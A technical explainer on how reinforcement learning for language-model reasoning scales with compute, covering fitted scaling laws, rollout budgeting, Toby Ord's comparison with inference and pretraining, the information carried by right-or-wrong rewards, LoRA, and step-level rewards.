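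Whether a choice affects the ceiling or only the speed depends on the rest of the recipe. The team combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Nearly all of these runs had the same ceiling within the margin of error, including the run without 32-bit precision and the run without CISPO. Going back to DAPO's loss reduced B from 2.01 to 1.77 but barely changed the ceiling. The earlier jump from 0.52 to 0.61 therefore came from fixing a weakness in the starting recipe, and a developer cannot expect the same gain in a run that is already stable. The team kept 32-bit precision because it still improved the results on Scout.

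Larger resources raised the ceiling even with the full recipe:

| ScaleRL run | Fitted ceiling A | Cmid in GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: 8 billion parameters, 768 rollouts per step, about 14,000 tokens per rollout | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Rollouts of up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| 2,048 rollouts per step | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 |

Training with longer rollouts or larger batches took more than four times as much compute to reach the halfway point. Scout had the highest performance ceiling, and it surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of that model's RL compute.

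### Power laws across model sizes

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, varied the model instead of the recipe. They used GRPO on about 50,000 mathematics problems to train 63 models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Their measure was the error rate L, which is 1 minus the pass rate, on 500 other problems. On a graph with two logarithmic axes, the error rate fell along a nearly straight line:

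log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N), with k(N) = Kmax / (1 + N0/N).

N is the number of parameters, and E(N) sets the height of the line. The slope k(N) measures how fast a model of that size learns. k(N) reaches half of Kmax, its maximum, when the model has N0 parameters, and levels off as N increases further.

In one of the fits to base models, Kmax is 0.135 and N0 is 13.1 billion. That gives a slope of about 0.05 for the 7-billion model and 0.11 for the 72-billion model. With ten times more compute, the smaller model makes 10% fewer errors and the larger one makes 23% fewer. The larger model needs about 430 times more compute to halve its error rate. Even a model of unlimited size, with a slope of 0.135, would need 170 times more.

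Tan and colleagues fitted the law to models of up to 32 billion parameters and used it to forecast how fast the 72-billion-parameter model would learn. The forecast agreed well with the results. Meta's Llama 3 models followed the same formula with a lower Kmax, about 0.09. At small compute budgets, the 32-billion model beat the 72-billion one because the same compute allowed more training steps. The team's compute figures exclude generation, but including it would multiply every figure by about the same factor, which would shift the lines sideways without changing their slopes.

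A power law in the error rate also implies a ceiling, but always at a pass rate of 1, which the 100,000-hour run suggests is too optimistic. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues give an alternative law with a minimum error rate for each model size, because their learning curves are S-shaped on logarithmic axes. Under that law, reinforcement learning can lower the error rate of the 3-billion-parameter model by at most 7 percentage points and that of the 32-billion-parameter model by at most 33. As in Khatri and colleagues' data, the power law describes part of an S-curve.

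Additional compute can go toward repeating problems instead of adding new ones. With the total number of training examples fixed, Tan and colleagues repeated each problem up to 25 times without a significant loss in performance, although 100 repeats led to overfitting. The gains hardly extended beyond mathematics. Scores on programming and science questions stayed nearly flat during training, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

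### Why a log-linear law must fail

A third kind of law appeared in April 2026 in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the announcement of a reasoning model. Meta reported "log-linear growth" in accuracy on the training problems, meaning that each doubling of the number of training steps added the same number of percentage points. Accuracy also rose smoothly on tasks outside the training set. The announcement has graphs but no formula, and it measures compute in steps, not FLOP. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, cite it as a source for the law

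R = R0 + b × log(C/Cref),

where b is the slope and R0 is now the pass rate at some reference amount of compute, Cref.

Such a law has no upper limit, but a pass rate cannot exceed 1. For the first recipe in the worked example, the S-curve's slope at Cmid is (A − R0) × B/4 per unit of natural logarithm, or 0.173 for every tenfold increase in compute. A straight line with that slope that passes through 0.45 at 4,000 GPU-hours gives 0.55 at 16,000, close to the curve's 0.54. At 64,000 it gives 0.66, while the curve has reached only 0.58. The line passes 1 at about 6 million GPU-hours and is negative below about 10 GPU-hours.

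A log-linear law can thus be accurate over the steep part of a run. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues fitted both laws to the same runs, the curves were often nearly indistinguishable over the fitted range, and in mathematics their forecasts stayed accurate up to about twice the compute used for fitting. A good fit to the middle of a run therefore reveals little about the ceiling. Meta's graphs show that Muse Spark was still improving steadily, but not where the improvement would have stopped.

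### Dividing a budget of rollouts

These laws treat compute as one quantity, but the developer has to decide how to spend it. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, counted the budget in rollouts and divided it into three factors:

total rollouts = problems per step × rollouts per problem × steps.

With 32 problems per step, about one million rollouts allow 4,096 steps at 8 rollouts per problem, or 64 steps at 512. Using 8 rollouts per problem updates the model more often, but each update relies on noisier comparisons and a much less accurate estimate of how often the model solves each problem.

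The team used about 120,000 Nvidia H200 GPU-hours to test such combinations on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. For the main experiments, it built an easy and a hard problem set. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model initially solved each easy problem in 30% to 60% of attempts and each hard problem in at most about 6%.

Small groups of rollouts performed best when the compute budget was small. They improved quickly and then stalled, and larger groups overtook them as the budget grew. The best group size also followed an S-curve as the budget increased. With 32 easy problems per step, it levelled off at 512 rollouts per problem, and groups of up to 2,048 brought no further improvement. On the hard problems, it levelled off at a smaller size. Much of a large group's compute goes to hard problems the model never solves, which provide no training signal, and more frequent updates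 on the solvable ones worked better.

Large groups mostly increased the share of easy problems that the model solved in all four attempts, while on hard problems they increased the share it solved at least once in four attempts. A developer who cares about reliability may therefore choose a different group size from one who wants the model to solve new problems.

The result is a little surprising, because theory for the simplest case, where the model learns each problem separately, favors more steps over larger groups. Cheng, Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to interference between problems, where an update that helps with one problem can undo progress on another. After training, the model almost never solved some easy problems that it had initially solved a third to a half of the time. Larger groups spread the improvement more evenly across problems.

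The number of problems per step mattered less than the number of rollouts per problem, especially on the easy set. Varying the number of problems changed the final score by 1.9% on the easy set and 2.2% on the hard set, compared with 9.2% and 3.1% for rollouts per problem. The team recommends choosing the number of rollouts per problem to suit the compute budget, using the smallest number of problems that keeps training stable, and using the remaining compute for more training steps.

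The earlier experiments are consistent with this, although they covered a much narrower range of group sizes. Tan and colleagues tried groups of 4 to 32 and also found that small groups were better on small budgets and large groups on large budgets. Khatri and colleagues tried groups of 8 to 32 while holding the batch size fixed, and the ceiling changed by at most 0.025. The best group size also depends on the training set. When Cheng, Xie and colleagues cut the number of problems from 6,000 to 500, the best size fell from 512 to 256, and groups of 512 led to overfitting.

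### Training compute against inference compute

A developer can also improve performance without further training by letting the model write longer answers. OpenAI's announcement of o1 included one graph of AIME accuracy against RL compute and another against inference compute. OpenAI removed the numbers from both compute axes, but the axes are logarithmic and each covers a factor of about 100.

In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord compared how steeply accuracy rises with inference compute and with RL compute. With 100 times more inference compute, accuracy rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times more RL compute, it rose from about 33% to 66%, about half the slope. Ord concluded that RL needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same benefit, so 10,000 times more RL compute raises accuracy as much as 100 times more inference compute. In OpenAI's graph for o3, accuracy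 rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold range of compute, which is consistent with Ord's conclusion.

Ord's figure depends somewhat on the assumed shape of the curve. If scores rise in a straight line, by 33 points per hundredfold increase in RL compute, going from 20% to 80% takes about 4,300 times more compute. If they follow an S-curve that runs from 0% to 100% through the same two points, it takes about 11,000 times more. Under either assumption, increasing RL compute is much the less effective way to raise scores on this exam.

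If Ord is right, using ten times more RL compute improves accuracy about as much as using three times more tokens per answer (3 is roughly the square root of 10). He found a difference of about this size between o1 and o3 when he compared their accuracy at equal numbers of tokens. He found a similar difference between o3 and GPT-5, but he had to assume that GPT-5 used ten times more RL compute.

Ord then extended the comparison to pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. The researcher Andy Jones and Epoch AI estimated that such a step improves performance about as much as using 1,000 times more inference compute, or three tenfold increases. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, matching the step takes one million times more RL compute. This figure is very uncertain because it multiplies two rough exponents.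 If RL needs only 1.5 times as many tenfold increases, the factor is about 32,000.

Like Epoch AI, Ord expected that once RL took up a large part of the training budget, developers could no longer scale it up without greatly increasing total training compute. When RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord read a chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 as showing that the company had reached that point. He expected that other developers could perhaps increase RL compute tenfold once more without adding much to the total. After that, he expected developers would have to rely mostly on inference compute, which is needed for every answer.

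#### Replies to Ord

One critic objected that Ord's exchange rate holds only while extra inference still helps. A model's accuracy eventually levels off as it reasons for longer, and reinforcement learning raises the level it reaches. The critic doubted that Grok 4 before reinforcement learning could match the finished model by reasoning 100 times longer.

Ord agreed that reinforcement learning makes longer reasoning useful, and he considers this its main benefit. He had estimated that an early reasoning model gained more from using reasoning traces about 30 times longer than from improving at a fixed length. Khatri and colleagues' results support this account. Allowing rollouts of about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised the performance ceiling, but the model needed far more training to benefit.

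Ord and the critic still disagreed about who would pay. The critic expected that models that think for longer would complete longer and more valuable tasks, and that customers would pay more for these. Ord replied that a subscriber who now pays about a dollar a day will not pay a thousand dollars a day for better answers to the same questions, though he conceded that some businesses might pay much more than they do now.

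Ord had linked the shallow slope to how little information a right-or-wrong reward carries compared with pretraining text. Another reply pointed out that if reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times more compute for the same progress, the curve would only shift right on a logarithmic axis, without changing slope. The slope becomes shallower only if training becomes less efficient as the run goes on.

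Accuracy rises more slowly with compute when rollouts lengthen during training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew from about 500 tokens to 9,000 over 8,000 steps, or roughly one token per step. When length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times more compute allows only 10 times more steps. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against the logarithm of compute is then half what it would be with rollouts of constant length. More generally, if length grows as the number of steps to the power p, the slope is divided by p + 1.

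That could account for the full factor of two between RL and inference in Ord's comparison, but only if o1's answers grew as R1-Zero's did and accuracy follows the assumed logarithm. Ord worked through this calculation in the discussion and thought it might explain more of the effect than he had first allowed. If so, one possible remedy is to limit how fast answers grow during training.

Ord estimated that reinforcement learning (RL) needs three times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining for the same improvement. The same critic guessed between 1.5 and 2 times as many. Matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute would therefore take a 1,000,000-fold increase in RL compute by Ord's estimate, and a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold increase by the critic's. The critic guessed lower on the grounds that developers had been increasing RL compute faster than their supply of good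 problems. As RL compute becomes expensive, developers have more reason to spend money on problems too, which should make performance rise faster with RL compute.

Developers can still have reason to spend on reinforcement learning if Ord's slopes are right. Suppose a company spends T on reinforcement learning and U on answering users, and performance grows as log T + 2 log U. An extra dollar then adds 1/T in training and 2/U in use. The best division makes these equal, so U = 2T, and the company spends a third of this money on reinforcement learning whatever the total. Under these assumptions, both amounts grow by the same factor, whereas Ord suggested in the discussion that inference should grow 10,000-fold when reinforcement learning grows 100-fold, which would steadily shrink reinforcement learning's share. The one-to-two ratio also matches Patel's version of the lifetime budget, which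 gives a quarter to reinforcement learning and half to users.

#### Evidence from other training runs

Khatri and colleagues' curves are much steeper than OpenAI's. An S-curve from 0 to 1 through the two ends of the o3 graph has a B of about 0.33, while ScaleRL's standard run has a B of 1.92. ScaleRL went from half of its gain to nine tenths with about three times as much compute, then flattened, whereas OpenAI's models kept improving as compute grew by a factor of 10,000. The tests differ, which may explain part of the gap. ScaleRL's model and problems also stayed fixed, while OpenAI could have changed both between o1 and o3. OpenAI's long, shallow line may therefore join several shorter S-curves, each with a higher ceiling than the last. If so, Ord's exchange rate describes one company's progress over two releases, including any gains from new data and methods.

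The IsoCompute results support the same conclusion. Performance levels off in a run with 8 rollouts per problem at a budget where a run with more rollouts is still improving, so the slope of performance against compute depends on how the developer divides the compute. OpenAI has not disclosed how it divides its own.

Muse Spark provides more recent evidence on whether RL helps mainly by making answers longer. Meta trained the model with a penalty for thinking time. On some tests, including AIME, its answers first grew longer as it improved, then became much shorter while it still solved the problems, and later lengthened again as its accuracy rose further. The shortening counts against the view that gains from RL always require more tokens each time the model is used. The later rise in both length and accuracy fits Ord's account better.

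Meta also reported that pass@16 on the training problems grew log-linearly along with pass@1. If 16 attempts per problem could replace the extra training, pass@16 would have stayed flat while pass@1 caught up. This result supports the critic who argued that reinforcement learning raises the level at which inference stops helping, but only for up to 16 attempts and on problems the model had trained on. Meta's text doesn't include token counts or FLOP, so we can't use it to calculate a new exchange rate to compare with Ord's.

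## How much a single right-or-wrong reward can teach

Ord attributed part of the weak return on RL compute to the reward. A rollout may run to tens of thousands of tokens but receives only one right-or-wrong reward. The amount of information in that reward depends on how often the model succeeds.

### The information in one reward

A bit, the unit of information, is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Less likely events contain more information. An event with probability p contains −log2 p bits, so an event with a one-in-eight chance contains 3 bits.

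If a model solves a problem with probability p, a success contains −log2 p bits and a failure −log2(1 − p). Weighting each by how often it occurs gives the average information per rollout, or entropy:

H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p).

A right-or-wrong reward contains at most 1 bit of information on average, which happens when the success rate is 0.5. At a success rate of 0.01, a success contains 6.6 bits but occurs about once in a hundred rollouts, while a failure contains only 0.014 bits because it is expected. The average is 0.08 bits per rollout. At a success rate of 0.001, the average is 0.011 bits.

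Even these figures can be too high when a problem has one correct answer. Sixteen rollouts can then reveal at most which of 16 different answers is correct, or that none is. That is 17 possible outcomes, or at most 4.1 bits, and fewer if several rollouts give the same answer. The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) gives the general limit for K rollouts as log2(K + 1) bits.

GRPO has a further weakness, because a group whose rewards are all equal produces no update. A group of 16 contains at least one success and one failure with probability 1 − p^16 − (1 − p)^16:

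| Success rate | Bits per rollout | Groups of 16 with both results |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | over 99.9% |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.81 | 99% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.08 | 15% |
| 0.001 or 0.999 | 0.011 | 1.6% |

At a success rate of 0.01, 85% of groups give no training signal, though the developer still pays to generate them. Most of the remaining groups contain exactly one success, which gets an advantage of +3.87, while each of the 15 failures gets −0.26. Training on such problems therefore alternates between no signal and large updates that depend on one lucky rollout.

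In practice, many rollouts are wasted because every answer in their group gets the same reward. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) reports two runs that generated 1,152 rollouts per iteration in groups of four. At the last logged iteration, only 432 rollouts in one run and 240 in the other came from groups with both right and wrong answers. Groups of four are especially prone to this, since even at a success rate of 0.5, one in eight on average will be all right or all wrong.

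### Choosing problems the model sometimes solves

The most useful problems are therefore those the model solves about half the time. One way to find them is to test every problem before training. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) ran a weaker and a stronger model 16 times each on every problem and dropped those the weaker one consistently solved. For science questions, where grading was less reliable, it kept only those on which the stronger model's success rate was at least 0.5 higher than the weaker model's. A gap that large suggests the question is hard and the answer key is correct.

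Success rates change during training, so a selection of problems made before training goes out of date. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures the rates again during training and can, for example, keep only problems with a rate between 0.25 and 0.75. The paper justifies this by arguing that the learning signal is roughly proportional to the variance of the reward, p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. The variance is 0.25 at a success rate of 0.5, 0.19 at 0.25 or 0.75, and 0.01 at 0.01. On five mathematics tests, the filter raised average scores by 4.2% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 4.5% for one with 7 billion.

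*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser rule called dynamic sampling, which discards only the uniform groups and then samples more problems until the batch is full. The team had noticed that the share of problems with all-correct groups kept growing during training, so batches contained fewer and fewer useful problems.

Plain GRPO brought a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 30% on AIME 2024, and the complete DAPO method brought it to 50%. Dynamic sampling added 8 of those 20 points, more than any of the other four changes. The DAPO team added it last, so the 8 points measure its effect only in combination with the other changes.

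The extra rollouts can be expensive. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates how many rollouts of one problem it takes, on average, to obtain both a success and a failure:

1/(p(1 − p)) − 1.

Getting at least one right and one wrong answer to a problem takes an average of 3 rollouts at a success rate of 0.5, about 100 at 0.01 and about 1,000 at 0.001. DAPO moves on to other problems instead of retrying the same one, but if every problem had a success rate of 0.01, it would still generate about 108 rollouts for each usable group of 16. Yu and colleagues still found that training took about as long as before, because the longest rollouts determined how long each step took and the model needed fewer steps.

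*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports a less favorable result for dynamic sampling. After accuracy peaked at around step 75, the run with dynamic sampling improved less than the run without it, and each step took more compute. The paper suggests that the filter may remove all the correct responses to a problem and leave only bad ones to compare. But DAPO's rule keeps or drops whole groups of responses, so it does not do this, and the cause of the poor result remains unclear.

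Developers can also waste fewer rollouts. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) samples responses to each problem in stages and stops once a correct one appears. If every response is wrong, it replaces one of them with a correct response from earlier in training, if available.

A policy that earns no rewards learns nothing, as John Schulman points out in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), so no filter helps if the model never succeeds. Reinforcement learning needs a base model that already solves some of the problems. DeepSeek-R1-Zero began at 15.6% on AIME 2024, and a problem solved at that rate yields 0.62 bits per rollout.

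### One score for thousands of tokens

The credit assignment problem is working out which actions led to a reward. GRPO doesn't solve it within a rollout, because it gives every token the same advantage. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves this.

The shared advantage makes the update for each token very noisy. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) treats a rollout's advantage as the sum of a contribution from each token. The update for one token should depend on that token's contribution, but GRPO uses the whole sum for every token.

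Suppose a rollout has 10,000 tokens whose contributions are independent and equally variable. The variance of the sum is then 10,000 times that of one token, so the noise in a token's update is typically 100 times as large as the signal. Averaging over n rollouts divides the noise by the square root of n, so it takes about 10,000 rollouts to reduce the noise to the size of the signal. Real contributions are neither independent nor equally variable, but the noise still grows with rollout length. Averaging works only for patterns that recur across rollouts, such as checking a result.

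The problem is worst for agents that carry out long tasks. *DRACO* (2026) notes that GRPO gives identical credit to every decision in such a task. If an agent makes forty good decisions and one mistake that causes the task to fail, the update discourages all forty-one. Step rewards could distinguish the good decisions from the mistake, provided that someone or something can grade the steps.

### Ord's comparison with pretraining

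Pretraining compares the model's prediction with the actual text at every token. Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025) estimates how much more information this provides than a single right-or-wrong reward for the same computation.

A model's vocabulary contains 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, so identifying one takes about 16 bits, which is the most a token can contain for an untrained model. This falls to about 11 bits once the model's predictions reflect how common each token is, and Ord put it at about 3 bits for most of pretraining.

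For reinforcement learning, Ord assumed rollouts of at least 10,000 tokens, since DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 on AIME problems. One reward per rollout then gives less than 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than pretraining. He guessed that OpenAI's o3 used about a million output tokens per attempt on the longest software tasks it could complete half the time, which makes the deficit roughly a millionfold or more. Across all cases, he estimated that reinforcement learning gives 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per token than pretraining.

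DeepSeek's published figures allow a similar comparison per GPU-hour. R1-Zero's 5.3 million rewards contained at most one bit each, or about 53 bits per GPU-hour. Pretraining its base model processed about 5.6 million tokens per GPU-hour, or 17 million bits at 3 bits per token. Pretraining therefore supplied at least 300,000 times as many bits per GPU-hour. This ratio is much larger than Ord's figure for rollouts of this length because generation uses the processors inefficiently.

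Ord's figure of 3 bits per token probably overstates what a model retains from pretraining. He checked it against GPT-4, which he took to have 10¹² parameters and 10¹³ tokens of training text. At about 30 bits of storage per parameter, that gives 3 bits per token. However, Thinking Machines cites experiments in which networks could store only about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, which would lower the figure to 0.2 bits per token. Even then, pretraining would leave at least 2,000 times as much information per token in the model as reinforcement learning with 10,000-token rollouts would offer.

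Ord cautioned that his numbers are upper limits on what a model could learn under either method. He also noted that a score for partial success can contain more than one bit. A grade from 1 to 10, for example, contains up to 3.3 bits, according to *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026).

### Patel's version

Dwarkesh Patel, in *bits per sample*, writes the efficiency of training as a product:

bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample.

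Ord mainly compares samples per FLOP, because a single reward takes thousands of tokens to obtain. Patel argues that, for most of training, reinforcement learning also gets fewer bits from each sample.

Patel considered an answer one token long, to which the model assigns probability p. Pretraining shows the model the correct token, which provides −log2 p bits. Reinforcement learning shows it only whether its guess was right, which provides H(p) bits on average. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens guesses correctly about 1 time in 100,000, so it gets 16.6 bits from seeing the answer and an average of 0.0002 from the reward. In Patel's example, a model completing "The sky is" sees "blue" immediately in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it has to rule out wrong words one at a time.

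At a success rate of 0.01, Patel's formulas give 6.6 bits for the correct answer and 0.08 bits for the reward. At 0.5, they give 1 bit for each. Above 0.5, they give more bits for the reward, but only because they compare the surprise of one outcome with the average surprise over two. The correct answer never contains less information than the reward, because anyone who sees it can also tell whether a guess was right.

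Patel then plotted success rates on a logarithmic scale. He reasoned from scaling laws that raising the success rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes about as much compute as raising it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If so, a model that learned only from rewards would spend most of its training at success rates so low that the rewards provide almost no information.

This argument explains why pretraining comes first, but it is a weaker criticism of how developers use reinforcement learning, because they start it when the success rate is already well above zero. Patel similarly concluded that pretraining and longer reasoning both raise the success rate before the update, and that problems should get harder as the model improves. He pointed out that self-play raises the difficulty automatically, since an equally strong opponent keeps the success rate near 0.5.

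### How small an update suffices

If rewards contain so little information, a small change to the model should be enough to store it. Thinking Machines tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to each matrix of parameters:

W′ = W + γBA.

W is the original matrix, and γ is a fixed scaling factor. B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and their shared inner dimension is the rank. Full training of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 1 adjusts 8,192.

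Schulman expected low ranks to be enough because information about correctness enters the update only through the advantage. The update multiplies the advantage by a vector that gives the direction in which to change the parameters to make the rollout more probable. This vector may contain billions of numbers, but it depends on the model and the rollout, not on the reward.

In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 rollouts each. The rewards contained at most 320,000 bits, and rank-1 LoRA had about 3 million parameters to store them. With the best learning rate for each method, rank-1 LoRA matched full training's peak accuracy to within noise. Low-rank LoRA did fall behind in supervised fine-tuning once the data exceeded its capacity. A larger reinforcement learning experiment with a Qwen3 model gave nearly identical learning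 curves at every rank, although it limited rollouts to 8,192 tokens.

LoRA also saves some computation because it skips most of the work of calculating changes to the original parameters. An update takes slightly more than 4 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6. Generation still takes 2, so the total falls from 8 to about 6.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) took the idea much further by training only 13 numbers, a total of 26 bytes, or 208 bits. These numbers were shared across the whole model and expanded through fixed random matrices. Training them with GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Supervised fine-tuning of 13 parameters reached only 83%.

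Some of that gain may reflect answer format more than better reasoning. In another set of tests in the same paper, the untrained model already scored 88.2% on GSM8K, and training 13 parameters raised this to 91.8%. The gain was larger on six harder mathematics tests, where the average rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% after full training. Qwen models needed fewer trained parameters than Llama models at every size, and Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining may have included similar problems.

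Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model cheaply with LoRA in *Tina*. They suggest a related explanation, that LoRA quickly adapts the model to the format of reasoning that earns rewards while largely preserving what it learned in pretraining.

### Why few bits can still produce large gains

Bits measure how much information a model receives, not how useful it is. In the 13-parameter experiment, for example, a change of 208 bits produced about two thirds of the average gain from full training. Similarly, choosing the best of eight finished training runs requires at most 3 bits, but *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that such a choice can make a large difference to the score.

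Most of the information in pretraining text is irrelevant to any particular task. Ord and Patel both acknowledged this, and *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that its author calls speculative, gives it as the main reason reinforcement learning works. Many of the bits used to predict the exact wording of a web page don't help with mathematics, whereas every reward concerns the task itself. The post adds that strong gains can appear within ten training steps.

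The post's other evidence against counting bits per token is weaker. The post notes that fine-tuning a model on its own successful rollouts tends to work less well than reinforcement learning, even though fine-tuning provides a target for every token. The model wrote those tokens itself, so the only new information is which rollouts succeeded, and reinforcement learning uses that too.

The post accepts that rewards contain too few bits to teach a language from scratch. Ord proposed that this shortage limits the range of skills a model learns more than how well it learns each one. Pretraining improves thousands of skills that developers didn't choose, while reinforcement learning improves the ones they select. Tan and colleagues' experiments fit this proposal, since training on mathematics barely changed programming and science scores.

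A constant deficit in information per FLOP only shifts the curve, so it cannot explain the shallow slope that Ord reported in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, as he accepted. The information per FLOP would have to fall during the run, which happens when rollouts get longer or when the model comes to solve nearly all its training problems. If its success rate rises from 50% to 99%, each reward contains about a twelfth as much information. Harder problems restore the lost information but usually need longer rollouts. A problem solved 99% of the time in 2,000 tokens yields 0.04 bits per thousand tokens, while one solved half the time in 20,000 tokens yields 0.05, so the developer gains very little by switching to the harder problem.

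## Feedback richer than right or wrong

Developers can also get more information from each rollout by grading its individual steps, showing the model written criticism, or having another model score every token. These methods all need more than an answer key, and producing the extra feedback takes additional resources.

### Human grades for each step

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) is the first thorough comparison of step rewards and outcome rewards on a language task. Annotators at DeepMind read a 70-billion-parameter model's solutions to GSM8K word problems and marked the first step with a major mistake. Every step before it counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect. The researchers used the resulting 9,856 step labels, from 1,560 solutions, to train a reward model that scores steps.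 They trained a second reward model only on whether final answers were right.

In the training run with step scores, the policy generated 96 candidates for each step, kept the one with the highest score and continued from there. In the run with outcome scores, it generated 96 complete solutions and kept the best. The team then fine-tuned the policy on the solutions it had kept. The two methods had similar error rates, with wrong final answers on 12.9% of problems for step scores and 12.7% for outcome scores. Among solutions with the right answer, 3.8% and 3.4%, respectively, contained a faulty step.

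One reason for the tie is that the outcome reward model had learned to grade steps. Its predictions agreed more closely with the annotators' step labels than with the final answers it had trained on. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to GSM8K, whose problems are short and easy.

OpenAI repeated the comparison on harder problems with far more labels in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), collecting 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to competition problems from MATH. The reward model computes the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. Choosing among many solutions to each of 500 test problems, it picked a correct one 78.2% of the time. On 234 recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 100 solutions to each, it did so 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8%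 for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3% for a majority vote.

The two reward models had trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller, controlled comparison on identical data, using the large step model in place of human graders. Step labels produced a better reward model at every amount of data. But the team never used its reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the results don't show how much faster a policy would learn from a reward model trained on step labels.

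In principle, a model could learn much faster on hard problems from feedback that locates its mistakes. Lightman's annotators stopped at the first mistake, so for a wrong solution their labels add only the location of that mistake. If a solution has ten steps and the mistake is equally likely to be in any of them, its location provides log2 10, or about 3.3 bits, of information. At a success rate of 0.5, this raises the average information per rollout from 1 bit to 2.7. At a success rate of 0.01, the average rises from 0.08 bits to 3.4, about forty times as much.

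### Step labels from extra rollouts

Human labels are expensive, particularly for problems that few people can grade. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the annotators with more sampling. To label a step, a model continues the solution from that point eight times, and a program checks the eight final answers. The step counts as good if at least one of them is right. The team labelled about 440,000 solutions this way, trained a reward model on the labels, and used it to give two 7-billion-parameter models a reward after each step:

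| Model and test | Before RL | Outcome reward model | Step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 77.9% | 81.8% | 84.1% |
| Mistral 7B, MATH | 28.6% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | 66.6% | 70.8% | 73.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, MATH | 19.2% | 20.8% | 21.6% |

Step rewards beat outcome rewards every time, by 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points, but labeling the steps takes a lot of compute. For a ten-step solution, generating eight continuations from each of the first nine steps takes as many tokens as writing 36 complete solutions. The developer computes the labels only once, before reinforcement learning starts, but they describe the solutions the models wrote at that time.

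The labels are also lenient toward bad steps. If each continuation from a bad step has a 10% chance of recovering, at least one of eight will succeed 57% of the time, and the step will be labeled good. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) used another automatic method to produce 1.5 million step labels for 12,000 problems.

GRPO needs only a small change to use step rewards. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao and colleagues normalized the rewards of all the steps in a group and set each token's advantage to the sum of the normalized rewards from its own step onwards. Suppose a three-step rollout has normalized rewards of +1, +1 and −2. Tokens in the first step have an advantage of 0, those in the second −1 and those in the third −2. The update discourages the last step most, whereas an outcome reward would discourage all three equally.

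### Rewards for progress

In *Math-Shepherd*, a step can score well merely because the solution was already going well. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that a step's reward should be the change it makes to the chance of success. Suppose one step lowers the chance from 0.60 to 0.55 and another raises it from 0.10 to 0.30. Rewarding the chance of success after each step favors the first (0.55 against 0.30), while rewarding the change favors the second (+0.20 against −0.05). Rewarding the change also gives credit to useful steps in rollouts that go on to fail, so the policy keeps trying them.

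The chance of success depends on who finishes the solution. Setlur and colleagues call the model that does so the prover, and the reward for a step is

Q + α × (chance that the prover succeeds after the step − chance before it),

where Q is the policy's own chance of success after the step and α sets the weight of the progress term. Using the policy as its own prover adds nothing, because the standard update already takes the policy's own progress into account. A very weak prover fails whatever the step, and a very strong one succeeds whatever the step, so neither can distinguish good steps from bad ones.

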